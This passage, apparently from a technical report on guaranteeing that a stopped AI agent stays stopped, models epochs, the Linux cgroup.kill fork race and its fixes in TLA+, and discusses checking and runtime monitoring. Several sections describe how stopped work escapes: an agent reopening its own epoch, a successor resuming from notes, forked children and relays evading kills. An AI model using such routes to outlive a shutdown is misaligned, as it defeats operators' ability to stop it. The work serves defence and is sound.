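Epochs express that requirement for software. Each process, queued job and restart rule carries the number of the epoch in which someone authorised its work. Let tag[x] be the number that x carries, let epoch be the current epoch's number, and let open be true if someone has authorised work in the current epoch.

```
Stop      ≜ ∧ open
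            ∧ open'  = FALSE
            ∧ epoch' = epoch + 1
            ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨Live, tag⟩

Authorise ≜ ∧ ¬open
            ∧ open' = TRUE
            ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨epoch, Live, tag⟩

LiveIn(e) ≜ {x ∈ Live : tag[x] = e}

(Start)     □[∀x ∈ Live' \ Live : open ∧ tag'[x] = epoch]_vars
(Ended)     ∀e ∈ Nat : (epoch > e) ⇝ □(LiveIn(e) = ∅)
```

Start requires anything new in Live to belong to the current epoch, and someone must already have opened that epoch. Ended applies C to each stopped epoch separately, which leaves time for the kills. A stricter formula, in which nothing from epoch e exists from the moment of the stop, would require every process in e to die in the same step as the stop.

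Suppose tags are permanent and the supervisor eventually kills every process and cancels every job from a stopped epoch. Then Start implies Ended, because LiveIn(e) is finite at the stop and nothing can join it afterwards under Start, so it eventually becomes empty and stays empty. If nobody ever opens another epoch, C is also true.

The table compares the four policies. The restart rule and the queued job both date from before the stop.

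| Event after the stop | No ban | Permanent ban | Latch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| systemd restarts the helper before any reset | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| The queued job starts after an authorised reset | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| The operator starts a new build after the reset | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

Only epochs distinguish the old job from the new build. They also allow crash recovery, because systemd may restart the helper with the same epoch number if it crashes while that epoch is open.

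The main risk is that old work gets a new epoch number. If systemd labels each process it starts with the current epoch, the old helper restarts after the next authorisation as epoch 2 work, and Start is true. The restart rule must record the epoch in which it was created, and any process it starts must copy that number. Uwejan and Dogdu's counter would not work as an epoch because it gives every restarted instance a new value.

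Every program that can start work must also receive notice that an epoch has ended. The fault-tolerant algorithm of Fokkink and colleagues has a similar requirement for messages from crashed nodes. In one example, node 0 sends two messages to node 1 and crashes. Node 1 accepts the first before it detects the crash. The second is still in transit when node 2 announces termination, and node 1 ignores it on arrival. The announcement is correct because the definition of termination excludes messages whose receiver has already detected the sender's crash. Similarly, a supervisor need not remove an old job from a remote queue if the scheduler there has the new epoch number and will reject the job. Until the number arrives, the scheduler may still start the job.

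None of this prevents later respawning if the agent can take the Authorise step itself or cause another program to take it automatically. Permission to open an epoch or reset a latch must lie outside the stopped work.

An operator with proper authorisation could still start a new agent that reads the old one's notes and resumes the same task. Start is true in this case because the new process belongs to an open epoch. Whether the task has been respawned depends on what the operator meant to authorise, which an epoch number does not record. The specification could list the permitted tasks for each epoch, but someone would then have to decide when two tasks are the same.

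## A worked TLA+ model of fork racing with kill

A process can appear after a stop even if nothing restarts it, because its parent may be partway through a fork when the kill begins. Linux had this fault for more than three years. In 2021, Brauner added `cgroup.kill`, a file used to kill a whole control group. In January 2025, Heo asked him in *Maybe a race window in cgroup.kill?* (2025) whether a new child could escape the kill. Five days later, Butt (2025) replied in the same thread that the race was real, "though small", and then wrote a fix, *cgroup: fix race between fork and cgroup.kill*. The committed version identifies Brauner's change as the source of the fault and is marked for maintained kernels from version 5.14 onwards.

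### The two procedures

Heo broke each procedure into steps. A task is the kernel's unit of execution, and here each process has only one.

| Step | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| k1 | Sets the group's kill flag |
| k2 | Goes through the group's tasks and sends each one SIGKILL |
| k3 | Clears the flag |
| c1 | Copies the parent's data for the child |
| c2 | Takes the lock on the parent's signals |
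| c3 | Checks whether the parent has a fatal signal waiting, and abandons the fork if so |
| c4 | Commits to creating the child |
| c5 | Releases the lock |
| c6 | Adds the child to the group and tests the kill flag, killing the child if it is set |

The kernel has two chances to prevent an escape. If SIGKILL reaches the parent early enough, the fork ends at c3. If it arrives later, the flag should be set when c6 tests it. Heo worried that nothing forces c6 to happen before k3. A parent could pass c5, the kernel could then carry out k2 and k3, and the child would join a group whose flag was already clear.

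### A complete model

The model has one parent and at most one child. The set `members` holds the tasks in the group, and the set `signalled` holds the tasks that have received SIGKILL. The variables `fork` and `kill` record how far each procedure has got.

```
---- MODULE ForkKill ----
VARIABLES members, signalled, flag, fork, kill
vars ≜ ⟨members, signalled, flag, fork, kill⟩

Init ≜ ∧ members = {"parent"}
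       ∧ signalled = {}
       ∧ flag = FALSE
       ∧ fork = "idle"
       ∧ kill = "idle"

Check ≜ ∧ fork = "idle"
        ∧ fork' = IF "parent" ∈ signalled THEN "failed" ELSE "passed"
        ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨members, signalled, flag, kill⟩

Join ≜ ∧ fork = "passed"
       ∧ fork' = "joined"
       ∧ members' = members ∪ {"child"}
       ∧ signalled' = IF flag THEN signalled ∪ {"child"} ELSE signalled
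       ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨flag, kill⟩

SetFlag ≜ ∧ kill = "idle"
          ∧ kill' = "set"
          ∧ flag' = TRUE
          ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨members, signalled, fork⟩

Signal ≜ ∧ kill = "set"
         ∧ kill' = "sent"
         ∧ signalled' = signalled ∪ members
         ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨members, flag, fork⟩

ClearFlag ≜ ∧ kill = "sent"
            ∧ kill' = "done"
            ∧ flag' = FALSE
            ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨members, signalled, fork⟩

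Next ≜ Check ∨ Join ∨ SetFlag ∨ Signal ∨ ClearFlag
Spec ≜ Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

NoEscape ≜ (kill = "done") ⇒ (members ⊆ signalled)
====
```

SetFlag, Signal and ClearFlag are k1, k2 and k3. Check combines c2 to c5, because the lock on the parent's signals stops a signal from arriving partway through. Join is c6. The kernel holds another lock while it adds the child and reads the flag, so the flag cannot change between the two. The kernel sends the child's signal slightly later, but before the child runs any of its own program. The model omits c1 because it has no effect on the group.

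Signal is less realistic because it signals every member in a single step, whereas the kernel signals them one at a time.

A parent that receives SIGKILL after Check can still complete Join, because a task inside the kernel finishes its fork before the signal ends it. The model therefore leaves the signalled parent in members. It has no fairness conditions, because the required property is an invariant.

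That invariant is NoEscape: once the kill has finished, every member of the group has been signalled. The guarantee the user wants, B, also requires the signalled tasks to die, which depends on the assumptions about uninterruptible sleep discussed earlier.

### The child that escapes

The kill takes three steps and the fork takes two, or one if it fails, so there are nine complete interleavings. In two of them, Check comes after Signal and the fork fails. The table shows what happens to the child in the other seven. These results and the traces that follow were worked out by hand, not by a model checker.

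| | Join before SetFlag | Join between SetFlag and Signal | Join between Signal and ClearFlag | Join after ClearFlag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before SetFlag | signalled | signalled | signalled | escapes |
| Check between SetFlag and Signal | cannot occur | signalled | signalled | escapes |

Both escapes have the same cause. The parent passes its check before Signal, and the child joins after ClearFlag. This is the first of them in full:

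| State | Step | flag | members | signalled | kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial state | false | {parent} | ∅ | idle |
| 1 | Check: the parent has no signal waiting | false | {parent} | ∅ | idle |
| 2 | SetFlag | true | {parent} | ∅ | set |
| 3 | Signal | true | {parent} | {parent} | sent |
| 4 | ClearFlag | false | {parent} | {parent} | done |
| 5 | Join: the flag is clear | false | {parent, child} | {parent} | done |

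NoEscape is true in state 4, when the kill finishes, and false in state 5. A test that inspects the group only when the kill finishes would miss the fault. A specification that required members ⊆ signalled only in the step that sets kill to "done" would miss it too.

Suppose a supervisor writes to cgroup.kill and reports success only after populated becomes 0. If the child keeps running, populated stays at 1 and the supervisor never makes a false report. D is true but B is false, and the person who pressed stop waits for a process that nobody has killed. The supervisor can kill the child by writing to cgroup.kill again after a timeout, but if the child is forking at that moment, the new process may escape in the same way.

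### A counter in place of the flag

Butt's repair gives each group a number that increases at every kill and never decreases. The fork saves this number before its check and compares it with the current one when the child joins. If the two differ, a kill has begun since the number was saved, and the kernel signals the child.

To model this, we replace flag with seq and cached, which both start at 0. The module now needs the standard Naturals module for addition. The variables members, signalled, fork and kill start as before.

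```
Cache ≜ ∧ fork = "idle"
        ∧ fork' = "cached"
        ∧ cached' = seq
        ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨members, signalled, seq, kill⟩

Check ≜ ∧ fork = "cached"
        ∧ fork' = IF "parent" ∈ signalled THEN "failed" ELSE "passed"
        ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨members, signalled, seq, cached, kill⟩

Join ≜ ∧ fork = "passed"
       ∧ fork' = "joined"
       ∧ members' = members ∪ {"child"}
       ∧ signalled' = IF cached ≠ seq THEN signalled ∪ {"child"} ELSE signalled
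       ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨seq, cached, kill⟩

Bump ≜ ∧ kill = "idle"
       ∧ kill' = "set"
       ∧ seq' = seq + 1
       ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨members, signalled, cached, fork⟩

Signal ≜ ∧ kill = "set"
         ∧ kill' = "done"
         ∧ signalled' = signalled ∪ members
         ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨members, seq, cached, fork⟩

Next ≜ Cache ∨ Check ∨ Join ∨ Bump ∨ Signal
```

The kill no longer has a third step, because there is nothing to clear. Cache comes before Check in the kernel too. In Biederman's patch that added the check for a fatal signal, an abandoned fork has to cancel its control-group preparations, so those preparations, which include the caching, have already begun when the check runs.

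The repair handles the order Heo found. The fork caches the number, which is 0, and passes its check. The kill then raises the number to 1 and signals the parent, and then the child joins. Since 0 ≠ 1, the kernel signals the child, and NoEscape remains true.

#### An order with equal numbers

In the same model, a different order defeats the comparison:

| State | Step | seq | cached | members | signalled | kill |
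|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial state | 0 | 0 | {parent} | ∅ | idle |
| 1 | Bump | 1 | 0 | {parent} | ∅ | set |
| 2 | Cache: the fork copies the new number | 1 | 1 | {parent} | ∅ | set |
| 3 | Check: the parent has no signal waiting | 1 | 1 | {parent} | ∅ | set |
| 4 | Signal | 1 | 1 | {parent} | {parent} | done |
| 5 | Join: the numbers are equal | 1 | 1 | {parent, child} | {parent} | done |

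NoEscape is false in state 5. The comparison detects a kill that begins between Cache and Join. This kill began before Cache but signalled the members only after Check, so neither test detected it.

Of the ten complete orders in this version, three end with a failed fork, six end with a signalled child, and only this one ends with an escape. These counts are not probabilities, because on a real machine some orders happen all the time while others need an interruption at exactly the right moment.

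In the first model, the flag stayed set while the kernel sent its signals, so the model would have caught the child if the child had joined before ClearFlag. The counter therefore adds protection in one place but loses some in another, at least in these two models.

#### What the kernel's locks exclude

A model may allow an order of steps that locks prevent in the real program. Four locks appear in the original code, the repair and their discussion. The table covers an ordinary fork, in which the child joins its parent's group.

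| Lock | When the kill holds it | When an ordinary fork holds it |
|---|---|---|
| css_set_lock | During the increment, and again each time it moves to another task | While caching the number, and again while the child joins |
| cgroup_mutex | Throughout | Never |
| The lock on the parent's signals | While it delivers the parent's signal | During the check |
| cgroup_threadgroup_rwsem | Never | From caching to joining |

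css_set_lock makes individual steps indivisible, but both procedures release it between steps. The lock on the parent's signals forces the signal to come either before the check or after it, and the trace has it after. Either of the other two locks would exclude the whole order if both procedures took it in a way that made each wait for the other, but in each case only one procedure does.

Koutný (2025), replying to Butt in the original thread, made a similar point about the first race. He could not see that cgroup_mutex and css_set_lock alone ensured the ordering, and said the last lock would be "certain but heavy".

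So none of these four locks rules out the second order for an ordinary fork. The trace proves that the simplified model violates NoEscape, but it does not establish a bug in Linux. The model omits almost all of the code for forking and delivering signals, and something in that code may stop the child or prevent the order. In the patch discussion, Brauner approved the repair, Koutný reviewed it and Heo accepted it, and none of them mentioned this order. A kernel developer could test whether this happens in Linux by pausing the kill just after the increment and letting a fork run up to its last step.

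Linux also lets a program start a child directly in another control group. This kind of fork does take cgroup_mutex, so the kill cannot run between the fork's caching and joining steps, and the second order cannot occur.

### Keeping fork and kill apart

One design that satisfies NoEscape uses a lock to prevent the kill from overlapping with a fork. In a model where Signal is a single step, this requires neither a flag nor a counter. Join simply adds the child, Check works as in the first model, and the whole kill is:

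```
Signal ≜ ∧ kill = "idle"
         ∧ fork ≠ "passed"
         ∧ kill' = "done"
         ∧ signalled' = signalled ∪ members
         ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨members, fork⟩
```

The second line represents the lock. The kill cannot run while a fork is between its check and its last step, which leaves two cases:

1. If Signal comes before Check, the parent has a fatal signal waiting, Check fails, and no child ever joins.
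2. If Signal comes after Join, the child is already a member, so Signal includes it.

The order that defeated the counter is impossible here because it has Signal between Check and Join.

Brauner considered this design in 2021. His commit message describes taking cgroup_threadgroup_rwsem on the kill side, which would force all ongoing forks to complete before the killing started. He called it the simple solution for anyone who wanted stricter protection, but concluded it was unnecessary. Butt also rejected it in 2025 as "heavy handed", because it would add another way for cgroup.kill to stall. People often use cgroup.kill when a machine is short of memory, which is when a stalled kill is least useful.

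The lock also requires stronger fairness assumptions. In the first model, the kill never waits for the fork, so weak fairness of the kill's own steps guarantees that it finishes. With the lock, a fork that stalls after its check blocks the kill indefinitely, so the specification must also include the assumption that Join eventually happens. Even that is not enough if many parents are forking, because each new fork may begin before the previous one ends, and the kill may never acquire the lock. The lock then has to make new forks wait once a kill is waiting, which delays programs that are trying to start processes.

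FreeBSD's remedy of stopping all the descendants before looking for them also keeps forks and kills from overlapping. It has a comparable drawback, since the supervisor must wait for each descendant to stop.

For a tool that restarts services, a kill that hangs may be much worse than an escaped child. But the lock's guarantee seems worth a short delay when stopping an agent that may be doing damage, provided that the supervisor installs its fences first.

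### A flag that is never cleared

The other design keeps the flag from the first model and removes ClearFlag. Signal then changes kill directly to "done". The two cases depend on when the child joins:

1. If Join comes before SetFlag, the child is a member when Signal occurs, so Signal includes it.
2. If Join comes after SetFlag, the flag is still set, so the kernel signals the child as it joins.

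Neither case uses Check, so the invariant would be true even if the fork never checked for a fatal signal. The check is still useful because it can avoid the work of creating a child that is about to die.

The argument relies on the child becoming a member and reading the flag in the same step. Heo described the general rule when he fixed an earlier race in the freezer, the kernel feature that suspends all the tasks in a group. A new task must join the list of tasks that receive notifications before it adjusts to the group's current state. The freezer did this in the reverse order. If a freeze request arrived between the two steps, the child had already checked the group's state but was not yet on the list, so it stayed unfrozen.

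Brauner left out the stronger lock in 2021 partly because he wanted a kill to treat concurrent forks as a freeze does, since both made the same kind of test when a child joined. Koutný pointed out in 2025 that the freeze flag stays set until the next freeze or unfreeze, so a child that joins late should still find it. The kill flag disappeared after k3, so the comparison failed at that step.

Like a permanent ban on respawning, a permanent flag prevents anyone from reusing the group. If an operator puts a new build script into the group, the script can run because only a fork tests the flag, but every helper it forks dies at once. A supervisor therefore needs a new group after each kill, which is harder if other programs refer to the old group by name or have attached memory limits to it.

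Excluding this would need another property, because NoEscape does not limit which processes the kernel may kill. A kernel that killed every new process would satisfy NoEscape. The new property could require that a kill never signals a child whose fork began after the kill finished. The model would also need a second parent that enters the group after the kill, because the first parent has a fatal signal pending and cannot fork again.

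Until August 2026, the counter had a fault of this sort that affected children a program started directly in another group. The kernel cached the count for the parent's group but compared it with the count for the child's new group. If the two groups had been killed a different number of times, the kernel killed the child at once. A single write to cgroup.kill could cause this repeatedly for as long as the group existed. Koutný noted in his review of the repair that reading the new group's count was not strictly necessary for such forks, because cgroup_mutex already protected them. NoEscape was true throughout, which shows why a model of a kill mechanism should also include a process that ought to survive.

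#### Combining the flag and the counter

Koutný suggested that the counter works like a permanent flag, since it never returns to an earlier value. But each fork compares the counter only with its value when that fork started. This allows later forks in the same group to succeed, and in the model it also allows the escape with equal numbers.

The model suggests a way to keep the group usable without that escape. The kill sets the flag, signals the members, and then clears the flag and increases the number in a single step. A joining child receives a signal if the flag is set or the numbers differ. Any child that exists must have a parent that passed its check before Signal, so the fork cached the old number. There are then three cases:

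1. If the child joins before the flag is set, Signal includes it.
2. If it joins while the flag is set, the kernel signals it because of the flag.
3. If it joins after the flag is cleared, the number has increased and the kernel signals it because of the mismatch.

A process that enters the group after the kill can fork safely, because it caches the new number and finds the flag clear. This argument applies only to the model, since real code might have constraints that the model leaves out. The kernel developers did not propose this combination in their discussion.

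### Signalling one task at a time

All these arguments treat Signal as a single step, but in the kernel, k2 is a walk along a list of tasks. Such walks used to hold css_set_lock from start to finish, which could block forks, exits and other group operations for a long time when the kernel was moving a group's memory to another part of the machine. An earlier change by Heo made them hold the lock only while moving to the next task.

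For the design with a permanent flag, the walk can replace Signal as follows. The sequence list replaces members, pos is the position of the next task to signal, and Join now appends the child to list. The module also needs the standard Sequences module.

```
SignalNext ≜ ∧ kill = "set"
             ∧ pos ≤ Len(list)
             ∧ signalled' = signalled ∪ {list[pos]}
             ∧ pos' = pos + 1
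             ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨list, flag, fork, kill⟩

Finish ≜ ∧ kill = "set"
         ∧ pos > Len(list)
         ∧ kill' = "done"
         ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨list, signalled, flag, fork, pos⟩
```

At the start, pos is 1 and list contains only the parent. The set members is now the set of tasks in list.

In the model, the escape with equal numbers can happen over a longer period if the counter version uses a walk over the list instead of a single Signal step. The parent previously had to cache the new number and pass its check between Bump and Signal. Now it can do both at any time until the walk reaches it, and the walk may have to pass a thousand other tasks first. The child must still join after the walk has ended, because if it joins sooner, it goes to the end of the list and the walk reaches it.

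The lock design still works if the kill takes the lock separately for each task. SignalNext then has the extra condition fork ≠ "passed", so once the parent has passed its check, the kill cannot signal the parent until the child has joined. By then the child is at the end of the list, and the walk reaches it later. The permanent flag also still works, because any child that joins after SetFlag receives its signal on joining.

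Both designs now need a further assumption: every task that is in the group when the walk starts, and is still there when it ends, has been signalled. Let atStart be a history variable containing the members at the start of the walk:

```
(Walk)  (kill = "done") ⇒ ((atStart ∩ members) ⊆ signalled)
```

Walk holds in the model because nothing ever leaves list, but real tasks exit or move to other groups. Suppose the list is ⟨a, b, c⟩ and the walk has signalled a, so pos is 2. If a then exits and the kernel removes it, the list becomes ⟨b, c⟩ and c moves to position 2. Unless the removal also adjusts pos, the walk never signals b.

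#### The migration race of 2026

Linux had a bug of this kind in the code that walks through a group's tasks. This code keeps a pointer to the next task instead of a number, so the kernel must advance the pointer whenever that task leaves the list. *cgroup: fix race between task migration and iteration* (Zhao, 2026) describes how this failed when a task moved to another group.

The kernel moves a task in two stages, first from the group's ordinary list to a second list for tasks about to move, and later to the new group. It advanced the pointer only at the later stage, when the pointer was already following the second list. Zhao's example has three tasks, with PIDs 101, 102 and 103. One program reads the group's cgroup.procs file while another moves 102 to a different group.

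| What happens | Ordinary list | Tasks about to move | Next task for the reader | PIDs read so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader starts | 101, 102, 103 | none | 101 | none |
| The reader collects 101 | 101, 102, 103 | none | 102 | 101 |
| The kernel prepares to move 102 | 101, 103 | 102 | 102 | 101 |
| The kernel advances the pointer along the wrong list | 101, 103 | 102 | none | 101 |
| 102 joins its new group | 101, 103 | none | none | 101 |

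The file shows only 101, although 103 has been in the group the whole time. Zhao's repair adds one line that advances the pointer to 103 before the kernel removes 102 from the ordinary list. The later adjustment must also stay, because a walk may begin after 102 has reached the second list. Zhao warns that without that adjustment, the kernel could crash or loop forever.

The race is hard to trigger. Zhao reproduced it by adding a long delay to the code that prints the file. NVD, the US government's software vulnerability database, lists the bug as CVE-2026-43439. The affected versions start with Linux 5.2 and some updates to older kernels, and continue until the releases that fixed the bug in 2026, such as 6.18.19 and 6.19.9.

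This race should not affect cgroup.kill. Its walk uses the same kind of iterator, but the kill holds cgroup_mutex throughout, and Brauner states that this protects it from concurrent moves. Zhao's example involves reading a file, and a supervisor without cgroup.kill gets its list of processes the same way. Such a supervisor could kill 101 and miss 103, even though 103 had neither forked nor moved. The condition Live ⊆ list could therefore be false even at the moment of reading, when it earlier seemed safe. Reading again after the move is complete shows 103, so a supervisor that keeps reading and killing until populated is 0 would find it on a later pass.

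## Checking the specification, and what a check leaves unproved

The fork and kill model has few enough possible orders of steps to check by hand. With a daemon, a queue and a few more processes, this becomes impractical and an engineer needs a tool. The tools differ in what they can show about B, which requires Live to become empty, and D, which requires every report of success to be true.

### Three tools for TLA+

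TLC visits every reachable state of a finite model, so the engineer must first limit how many processes the model contains. It can check both B and D, but the number of states and the running time rise steeply with the number of processes. For Safra's algorithm, Konnov and colleagues found that TLC took 42 seconds to check 1.3 million states with three nodes, and about 50 minutes to check 219 million with four. A small model can also miss an error. When they deliberately changed how the token takes its colour from the nodes, TLC found the error with four nodes but not with three, because the altered algorithm is correct for three nodes.

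Apalache turns the steps of a model into constraints and uses a solver to check whether any run of limited length breaks an invariant. It works best when every step preserves the invariant, because the solver then needs to check only one step and the result covers runs of any length. Konnov and colleagues used this method to check the safety property of their simpler model for 100 nodes in 20 seconds. Apalache suits D and Closed but not B, because in their comparison it could not handle fairness conditions, and without fairness B is false of any model in which the supervisor may do nothing.

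TLAPS checks proofs that people write, and these proofs can cover any number of processes. Konnov and colleagues proved the main invariant of Safra's algorithm in about a day, then wrote the 245-line liveness proof in less than another day. TLAPS had only recently gained support for liveness proofs then, and in October 2026 Strelbytska and colleagues still called that support limited.

### Process creation in other languages

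In Alloy 6, the existing processes form a set that can change between states, and creating a process adds a member from a fixed, finite stock. In Promela, the language of the model checker SPIN, the `run` operator creates a numbered process, which keeps its number after it finishes, until every process created later has been removed. In Event-B, an event creates a process by adding an unused element of a possibly infinite set to the set of existing processes. In Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, a model can keep the existing processes in a mathematical set of any size, and creating a process adds a member.

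These choices affect the relay, in which each process forks a successor and exits. SPIN allows at most 255 processes at once, so a direct translation of the relay into Promela runs out of process numbers. For Alloy, *Bounded Model Checking of Temporal Formulas with Alloy* (2012), which predates Alloy 6, explains that a trace that ends with work outstanding is a false counterexample to a liveness property. Only a trace whose last state loops back to an earlier one describes an infinite run, and a relay that always uses new names never returns to an earlier state.

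### Temporal proofs with TLA-Verus

Strelbytska and colleagues translate TLA+ specifications into Verus, where language models try to write the proofs. In the translation, a run is a function from the natural numbers to states. "Always" means that a property holds at every position in the run, and "eventually" means that it holds at some position. A proof of B in this form would cover any number of processes.

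The team started with 16,459 pairs, each consisting of a specification and one property. A conventional translation program produced 5,160 usable problems, and the language models proved 3,094 of them. A second translator, based on language models, produced 12,352 usable problems. The team attempted 500 of these and proved 492, but had chosen all 500 from pairs already proved in the first translation. The 98 per cent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform on problems that nobody had yet proved.

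In a separate test, eleven language models each attempted 40 problems, ten of which were liveness properties. On the versions from the conventional program, the models together solved 58 of 110 liveness problems, compared with 73 to 76 of 110 for each of the three other types of problem. The two strongest models solved all 40 problems.

The results suggest that writing a liveness proof is becoming much less of an obstacle, but the method has other limits. Strelbytska and colleagues cannot reliably tell a false property from a true one that is hard to prove. If the supervisor kills processes one at a time, a failed attempt to prove B would not by itself show that the relay was the cause. They also do not guarantee that a translation means the same as the original, and they leave the connection to working code for future work.

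### How a finite model hides the relay

In a model with five process names and no reuse, the relay has to end at p5. Weak fairness of Kill(p5) then requires p5 to leave Live, so TLC reports that B is true. With 500 names, TLC would take longer to report the same result, which is wrong for the real machine.

The same thing can happen if the model numbers its processes without limit and the engineer adds a state constraint, which stops TLC from exploring beyond any state that violates it. *Specifying Systems*, Lamport's 2002 book on TLA+, illustrates this with a variable x that starts at 0 and increases by 2 forever. The property ◇(x = 1) is false, but with a constraint on x, every infinite behaviour that TLC generates has x eventually stop changing, although the fairness condition requires it to keep increasing. TLC excludes these behaviours as unfair, has none left to test, and reports no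 error.

An alternative is to make the limit an invariant, so that TLC reports a violation when a run exceeds it instead of silently cutting the run short. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the length of message queues in its models of cooperating AI agents. With an invariant that allowed at most five processes in total, TLC would report a violation when the relay created a sixth.

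#### Recycling names

A better model limits how many processes exist at once and lets later processes reuse old names. According to TLA+'s *Liveness Checking Algorithm in TLC*, TLC looks for liveness violations by searching the state graph for cycles. Reusing names turns the endless relay into such a cycle. In the table, the stop command has already arrived, and each name consists of a slot (1 or 2) and a generation (a or b).

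| Step | Live afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | {1a} |
| 1a forks 2a, then exits | {2a} |
| 2a forks 1b, then exits | {1b} |
| 1b forks 2b, then exits | {2b} |
| 2b forks 1a, then exits | {1a}, as at the start |

Live is never empty on this cycle, even between the fork and the exit in each row. Weak fairness of Kill for each name does not rule the cycle out, because every process leaves Live, so TLC can report it as a violation of B.

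Without generations, the model might not show that the supervisor's list is out of date. If the listed process in slot 1 exits before the kill and a new process takes the slot, the supervisor kills the new process by accident.

The generations must also wrap round, as they do in the table. *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)* (Vanlightly, 2023) describes a model whose generation number could only grow, with a state constraint that stopped exploration at 3. Every behaviour eventually reached that value, so TLC checked liveness on none of them.

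A process name is safe to reuse only when no variable still contains it. If the supervisor's list contains 1a, the next process in slot 1 must get another name. The variable creator keeps the names of dead ancestors forever, so those names can never be reused. Replacing it with a label that each child inherits from its parent gives the same scope for living processes without keeping the names of dead ones. Strong fairness also needs care, because the formula treats every process that has ever been called 1a as a single process.

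#### Symmetry reduction

To save time, an engineer can tell TLC that process names are interchangeable. TLC then treats states that differ only in those names as one state, which can cut the number of states by a factor of up to 120 with five processes. But this can undo the benefit of recycling.

In a relay with two bare names, modelled with exits and kills as different steps, Live goes from {1} to {1, 2} to {2}, then back through {1, 2} to {1}. Symmetry merges {2} with {1}, so the cycle becomes {1}, {1, 2}, {1}. Process 1 then seems to stay in Live forever without the supervisor ever killing it. Weak fairness of Kill(1) excludes such a run, so a checker that doesn't account for the merging would discard a real violation of B.

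In *Symmetry and Liveness* (2015), a discussion among TLA+ users, Lamport confirmed that TLC may miss a liveness violation when symmetry is on. It may also print a counterexample that the model does not allow. For safety properties, symmetry is sound if the specification and the property are both symmetric, so an engineer can use it to check D and turn it off to check B. The problem lies in TLC's method and not in symmetry itself, since *Automatic Completion of Distributed Protocols with Symmetry* (2015) describes a purpose-built checker that combines symmetry reduction with liveness and fairness.

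### Models that pass because nothing happens

If Next omits the Stop action, stopped is never true and B holds in every run. If Next omits Fork, B may pass because the model has only one process to kill. TLC reports success in both cases, and its message doesn't show that an action is missing.

TLC's coverage report can help find such mistakes. It counts how often each part of an action has contributed to a new state. A count of zero for Stop or Fork means the step never occurred. The model may lack the action or be too small for the action to become possible.

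Another is to check properties that ought to be false:

```
NoStop   ≜  □¬stopped
NoSpawn  ≜  □[Live' ⊆ Live]_vars
```

TLC should report a violation of both properties, one with a run in which someone presses stop and the other with a run in which a process joins Live. If either property passes, the result for B is worthless. If the model is meant to include forks during the kill, the author should also check □[stopped ⇒ Live' ⊆ Live]_vars, which should fail too.

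Neither NoStop nor NoSpawn reveals a fairness condition that is too strong, because TLC ignores fairness when it checks safety properties like these. Suppose escaped becomes true when the helper moves permanently out of the supervisor's reach. The author can check this liveness formula:

```
escaped ⇝ FALSE
```

Since FALSE never becomes true, the formula holds only if no fair run contains an escape. It should therefore fail in any model meant to allow escapes. If it holds, the fairness conditions have ruled out the runs the author wanted to examine.

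Expert authors make mistakes of this kind too. In *What's Live?*, Chand and Liu (2020) compared the liveness claims for more than 30 algorithms that let computers agree on a value. Some claims rested on assumptions so strong that the result was trivial, and others on assumptions too weak for any liveness claim to hold. Strelbytska and colleagues discarded about 9 per cent (1,235 of 13,608) of the problems that their second translator had classed as provable, mostly because they were vacuous or Verus accepted them with an empty proof. Some of the discarded problems may simply have been easy.

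### From the model to the program

Even a perfect check of the model leaves open whether the program behaves like the model. The strongest connection is a refinement proof, which shows that every run of the program is also a run of the specification once one ignores the program's extra detail. In TLA+ this is an implication. If Program and Spec are the two formulas, the engineer proves:

```
Program ⇒ Spec
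```

The program then satisfies every property that Spec implies, including B. The proof must cover the fairness conditions as well as the individual steps. A supervisor that kills processes in a loop does not refine a specification whose only kill step is KillAll. The proof fails after the first kill in the loop, when Live has lost one member but still has others, because KillAll never produces that state.

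According to Strelbytska and colleagues, the earlier project Anvil used Verus to connect temporal specifications of Kubernetes controllers to the code that runs. Such a proof still relies on assumptions about the underlying software. A proof about a supervisor's code would normally assume that `cgroup.kill` works as the kernel's documentation describes, and the fork race violated that assumption.

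Conformance testing takes less effort. The engineer gives the model and the program the same operations and compares the results, as Khan did for SoundGate. This can reveal a disagreement, but it does not check orders of steps that the tests did not produce.

#### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample from a model checker can also be used to test the real program. Zheng and Zhang (2026) do this in *AgentRFC* for five protocols through which AI agents use tools or communicate with one another. They extract the requirements from each protocol's documents, build a TLA+ model and check it against 11 security principles, one at a time because TLC would otherwise stop at the first violation. A script then repeats the steps of each counterexample against the protocol's published software.

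They report 33 violations among the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, and ran 42 tests on real software. They call this application preliminary and have withheld the full evaluation, partly because some findings are still under coordinated disclosure.

Replay is valuable because the model may be wrong. Zheng and Zhang have one category for findings that come from an unsupported assumption in the model, and another for documents too vague to settle what should happen. The escape with equal numbers in the fork model is a candidate for replay.

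The principle closest to a stop guarantee requires a session's credentials to be revoked whenever the session is closed. This resembles a fence and does not cover processes that keep running without credentials. Like the other principles, it is an invariant, so a finite test can demonstrate a violation. But a counterexample to B is an endless cycle. A test that repeats the relay a thousand times would convince most engineers, but it cannot show that the relay would never have stopped.

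### Watching the running system

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system against a formula. Like a log, it can reveal a missed deadline but never a violation of B, because the helper may still terminate. It cannot confirm B either, because even after Live is empty, the daemon may start another process that never ends.

A more practical approach is to monitor the assumptions behind the proof of B. If the proof assumes that nothing joins Live after the stop, one late arrival shows that the assumption was false. If it assumes that the supervisor eventually signals each process, the engineer can set a time limit for that signal and raise an alarm when the limit passes. An alarm in either case would show that the proof no longer applies to this machine, though B could still be true.

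Some monitors also block forbidden steps. In the system by Xia and colleagues, the monitor rejects any message or lock request that the agents' verified protocol does not declare. It rejected 1,354 invalid attempts during 432 runs with one language model, but 8.8 per cent of those runs still ended in deadlock or endless activity without progress. The monitor does not check the order of steps, so agents could get stuck using only permitted operations. Even a monitor that blocked steps taken in the wrong order could not make an agent take the right one.

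Checking the protocol beforehand did reduce such failures. In a separate comparison of 270 runs on 15 tasks, they fell from 31.1 per cent with protocols that had not passed TLC to 14.1 per cent with protocols that had.

### What published models of agent systems check

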